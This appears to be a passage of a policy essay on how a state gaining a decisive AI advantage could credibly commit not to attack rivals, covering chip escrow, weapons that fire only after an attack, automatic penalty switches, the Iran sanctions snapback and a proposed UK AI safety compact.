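An automated retaliation system is most convincing as a threat when nobody can stop it. A state that has promised a human decision before every nuclear launch cannot credibly claim to have a nuclear system of this kind, because its rival would know that one of the two claims was false.

A lock that prevents a first strike is a less obvious case. It cannot start a nuclear war, so it is compatible with a promise never to let a machine launch weapons. But if the president orders a launch and the lock blocks it because its sensors detect no attack, the machine has overridden the president's order. Britain's promise to maintain human political control "at all times" might forbid this.

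The same difficulty affects a British proposal for a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

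- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The guardrail about stepping in effectively requires an override. If the compact applied to military systems, the override would weaken automated threats, because a rival could hope that someone would stop the machine. It would also weaken automated restraint, because someone could remove the restriction. Burnham's announcement was about AI in general and did not mention military systems, so this problem may never arise.

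Independent checks would give other countries better evidence about AI developers than the nuclear pledges give about launch systems, although experts could check only the developers they knew about. It is too early to say what the checks would measure, but Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, says the effort needs the United States and China to take part.

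### Leaving assets with a third party

Patell and Guest consider three stronger devices for a United States that seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They call all three speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to accept them today, because doing so would mean giving up part of its sovereignty.

One commitment states can realistically make is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. The deposit is a "reducible cost", as described in the earlier discussion of signals, and it can restrain even an aggressive state if that state values the deposit more than domination.

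The parties have to decide when to return the deposit. If the United States gets it back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can use without ever getting it back, such as AI chips. The United States could house a large number of chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The parties could instead return the deposit a set number of years after American AI reaches some level of ability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

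The deposit must also stay valuable even if AI makes the American economy many times larger. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The second idea seems unlikely to prevent a war, since a government willing to destroy another country would probably accept losing its artefacts.

An aggressive United States might also take the deposit back by force. The host could guard against this by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

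A rival could easily establish some of what it needs to know by sending inspectors to count the chips and confirm that the host's own forces guard them. But it would also need to believe that the host would carry out the penalty. The host has in effect made a threat, and it might lose its nerve when it had to act against the most powerful country in the world.

An escrow of chips can still deter the United States from attacking with a hidden weapon, because it would lose the chips whichever weapon it used. A hidden stock of chips is a bigger problem. Suppose the deposited chips are worth 150 to the United States and an attack would gain it 100. If it is certain to lose the chips by attacking, it does better not to attack. But if secret chips at home could do two-thirds of the same work, the loss would be only 50 and the attack would be worthwhile. The rival therefore still needs a reasonably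 accurate count of American chips, although the count can miss a few.

### Weapons that can fire only after an attack

A state could instead put the restriction inside the weapon. Patell and Guest call a weapon with built-in limits on its offensive use an "active shield", a term from a 1987 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. In the strictest version, the weapon cannot fire until it detects an attack on its owner. The owner can still retaliate, so it can still deter attacks.

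The nearest existing technology is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. These locks show that armed forces will accept restrictions on their most important weapons. However, they protect a government from its own officers, and the government can still order a launch. An active shield would have to restrain the government as well.

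The rival would need evidence that the lock is real, that the owner cannot remove it and that nobody can fool it. The owner might feed the sensors false signs of an attack to unlock the weapons, then use them for a first strike. An enemy might hide a real attack so that the weapons stay locked when the owner needs them. Patell and Guest point out that each side also has an incentive to propose a test that it secretly knows how to beat, which could make it hard to agree on one.

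A simpler restriction might avoid some of these problems. For example, a missile could disable itself if it entered a particular country's airspace. Its computer would only have to work out the missile's location, which is much easier than judging whether a war had begun. But the owner could not use the missile to retaliate against that country either, so it would need other weapons to deter that country.

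The main weakness of active shields is the state's unlocked weapons, declared or hidden. A state can reduce this problem without proving that it has no unlocked weapons. Suppose a successful first strike would take 400 missiles, and the state has 1,000 and puts locks on 800 of them. The remaining 200 are too few, so the rival is in danger only if the state has at least another 200 hidden. Inspectors have a much better chance of ruling out a secret force of 200 missiles than a single secret missile.

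Patell and Guest similarly argue that even incomplete active shields could reassure a rival if they made a first strike likely to fail and a defensive strike likely to succeed. This would no longer hold if one new weapon could do as much as 200 missiles, and rivals fear that advanced AI could lead to inventions of this sort.

### Automatic loss of assets

Another device would leave the weapons usable but punish their owner for firing first. Patell and Guest call it "automatic degradation". In their toy example, a switch cuts the power to crucial military data centres as soon as it detects an American first strike. It works like an escrow in which a machine holds the deposit. The machine could lock the assets for a limited time instead of destroying them, so that a mistake would do less damage.

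An active shield unlocks only after evidence of an attack, whereas automatic degradation locks after such evidence, so the ways to cheat differ. Under automatic degradation, an American government might try to escape the penalty by concealing its own first strike, and an enemy might try to cripple the United States by forging evidence of one. Patell and Guest suggest that forging a properly authenticated message may be harder than blocking a real one. With physical sensors, such as radar or seismometers, faking a signal may instead be easier than suppressing one completely.

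To believe in the penalty, the rival would need to know that the switch works, that the owner cannot disconnect it and that the assets matter. Inspectors could watch the switch cut the power to a known data centre. But as with the retaliation machines discussed earlier, the test would not reveal a hidden override, or a secret second power supply that the owner would turn on only in a war.

A spare data centre or a new AI system that the switch did not cover would also defeat the penalty. AI models are a poor choice of asset because an owner who expected to lose one could keep a copy. Power stations, chips and large weapons take longer to replace. Patell and Guest suggest that the switch could also respond to attempts to build unrestricted replacements, but only if someone detected them.

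### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a penalty with a similar structure, known as snapback. Iran received relief from UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any party to the agreement could complain of a serious breach. Unless the Council passed a resolution within a set period to continue the relief, the sanctions would automatically return.

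The voting rule made the penalty hard to block. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a country with an ally among them can usually avoid new sanctions. Under snapback, the Council needed a resolution to stop the sanctions from returning, and a single veto could defeat it.

Snapback was only partly automatic. A government had to decide to complain, and other governments then had to enforce the sanctions. These human decisions offer some protection against false alarms, but a powerful state could influence the people who make them. Patell and Guest's switch would respond to sensors instead of a complaint, and they leave open whether an automatic penalty should have an override like the Council's. A state with a decisive advantage might use an override to escape punishment, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous.

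The penalty for Iran also had a smaller gain to outweigh. Breaking the agreement might have given Iran a bomb, but not the power to ignore the rest of the world. A country that could dominate every state imposing sanctions would fear them much less.

### Turning a promise into a threat against oneself

Escrow and automatic degradation change what a state has to prove. A promise never to attack is a claim about every weapon the state has. With a penalty for attacking, the state only has to prove that the penalty exists and that the state cannot escape it. The penalty applies to every weapon too, so a state that attacks with a missile nobody knew about still loses its chips.

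To prove that it will never attack, a state has to show that none of its systems will, which requires a search for every weapon. The state can instead threaten itself with a penalty that would outweigh its gains if it attacked by any means. It then has to prove only that one such penalty exists, which it can do by making the penalty visible.

The penalty has to be large enough. Let G be the state's gain from attacking, F the value of what it forfeits and d the chance that an attack leads to the forfeit. The state does better to hold back when

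dF > G

In Patell and Guest's model, the forfeit is certain, so it only has to match the gain. In practice, someone has to notice the attack, work out who was responsible and impose the penalty before the attacker can prevent it. If the gain is 100, the chance of detection is 80 per cent and detection always leads to the forfeit, the forfeit must exceed 125. If AI raises the gain tenfold, the forfeit must exceed 1,250.

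| Chance that an attack leads to the forfeit | Forfeit needed for a gain of 100 | Forfeit needed for a gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 80% | More than 125 | More than 1,250 |
| 40% | More than 250 | More than 2,500 |
| 10% | More than 1,000 | More than 10,000 |

The chance that an attacker faces a response falls to 40 per cent if investigators have an 80 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and the third party then has a 50 per cent chance of daring to act. Finding a third party willing to act can therefore matter as much as improving detection.

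Detecting an attack is often easier than detecting a weapon. A missile strike would be obvious even if inspectors had missed the missile for years. But Patell and Guest also worry about devastating cyberattacks and carefully designed foreign influence operations, which may leave the victim unsure who was responsible. If a state that breaks its commitment has only a 10 per cent chance of forfeiting its deposit, the deposit has to be worth more than ten times what the state gains by cheating. A penalty is therefore a much better safeguard against open war than against secret sabotage.

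A state could make the penalty for attacking grow with its power by depositing a share of its chips in another country, to be forfeited if it attacks. Suppose all its chips are worth 500 to it, the gain from attacking is 100, and an attack would carry an 80 per cent chance of losing the deposit. The state would need to keep slightly more than a quarter of its chips abroad for the expected loss to exceed the gain. If AI raises the gain to 1,000 but the value of the chips to only 2,500, the required share rises to more than half. Few governments would put that much of their computing power within another country's reach.

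Larger deposits also increase the loss from a false alarm. Suppose the United States sees a 20 per cent chance of a preventive war in which it would lose 50, so removing that danger is worth 10. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a deposit of 125 by mistake, the average loss is 1.25 a year, which might be acceptable for a few years. With a deposit of 1,250, the average loss is 12.5 a year, which exceeds the benefit of 10 in a single year.

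The rival also needs more confidence in this kind of threat than in an ordinary one, because its own safety depends on the threat. An ordinary threat can work even when the rival thinks it is probably a bluff. Suppose the rival puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and will go on protecting itself unless that chance falls below 5 per cent. Even if a working penalty would rule out an attack, the rival has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the penalty works.

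### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and sure that it wanted to use that advantage to destroy other countries. But real rivals will probably have the doubts described earlier, so modest evidence of restraint might be enough to prevent a war.

The rival may also expect the lead to be temporary, in which case a promise would have to last only until the rival caught up. In the earlier example of successive American administrations, a rival that expected to catch up after three changes of government would put the danger at only 27 per cent.

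Weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI systems should behave. They also suggest giving Congress more information about secret weapons programmes and a larger role in any decision to strike first. A determined president might get round all of these measures. But if a rival puts the danger at 55 per cent and would start a war only above 50 per cent, reducing its estimate by a tenth, to 49.5 per cent, is enough to prevent the war.

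Laws written for human armies may not cover an attack by machines. A 2014 war powers bill that never became law would have applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no human troops and end much sooner. They also warn that new rules for such weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons are coming.

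### Ordering commitments by what a state must prove

The table lists the commitments by how much proof they require, from least to most. The order would change in some cases. For instance, a penalty would move down if the likely attack were hard to trace.

| Commitment | What the state must prove | Available evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation by one system | At least one system will punish an attack, and its owner cannot stop it | Public tests, inspection of one machine, spies' reports | A hidden override |
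| A limit on one declared system | This system cannot do a stated thing | Inspections, physical gaps, signed records of the code it runs | Later changes to the system, and every other system |
| A cap on large training runs | Nobody is using enough chips to break the limit | Chip counts, power meters, whistleblowers | Missing chips, and dangerous models that need less computing power |
| A penalty for attacking | The state would lose more than it gained, whatever weapon it used | Valuable assets in another country's hands | Whether anyone would trace the attack, and whether the owner could recover or replace the assets |
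| A ban on automated launch | No weapon can launch without a human decision | Public pledges, laws, visits to command posts | Hidden software, and systems that become automatic in a crisis |
| A promise never to attack by any means | No present or future system will attack | Past conduct, and evidence from all the other checks | Unknown weapons, and a change of leaders or aims |

A penalty is a less realistic commitment than a cap on training because its size depends on how much the state would gain from domination, which nobody can measure. To check a cap, inspectors can at least count chips. A ban on automated launch is less realistic still, because a state could break it with a few lines of code on an ordinary computer, and states guard their launch systems more closely than almost anything else. The ban is easier to prove than a promise never to attack, however, because it still allows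 people to order an attack.

The ease of proving a commitment is a poor predictor of whether a state will make it. Automated retaliation needs the least proof, but the nuclear powers' pledges discourage it and, on a strict reading, forbid it for nuclear weapons. A ban on automated launch is among the hardest commitments to prove, yet it is the one most nuclear powers have come closest to making. They give up little by accepting it, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval.

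Limits on declared systems are a more practical place to begin. A nuclear power could adopt the separation Kimball proposes between AI warning systems and launch authority, and let inspectors check it at one command post. The inspection would give other countries evidence beyond the government's word, though it would not prove that people control every launch. Even this would require the state to admit foreign inspectors, so the post could contain only equipment it was willing to show them.
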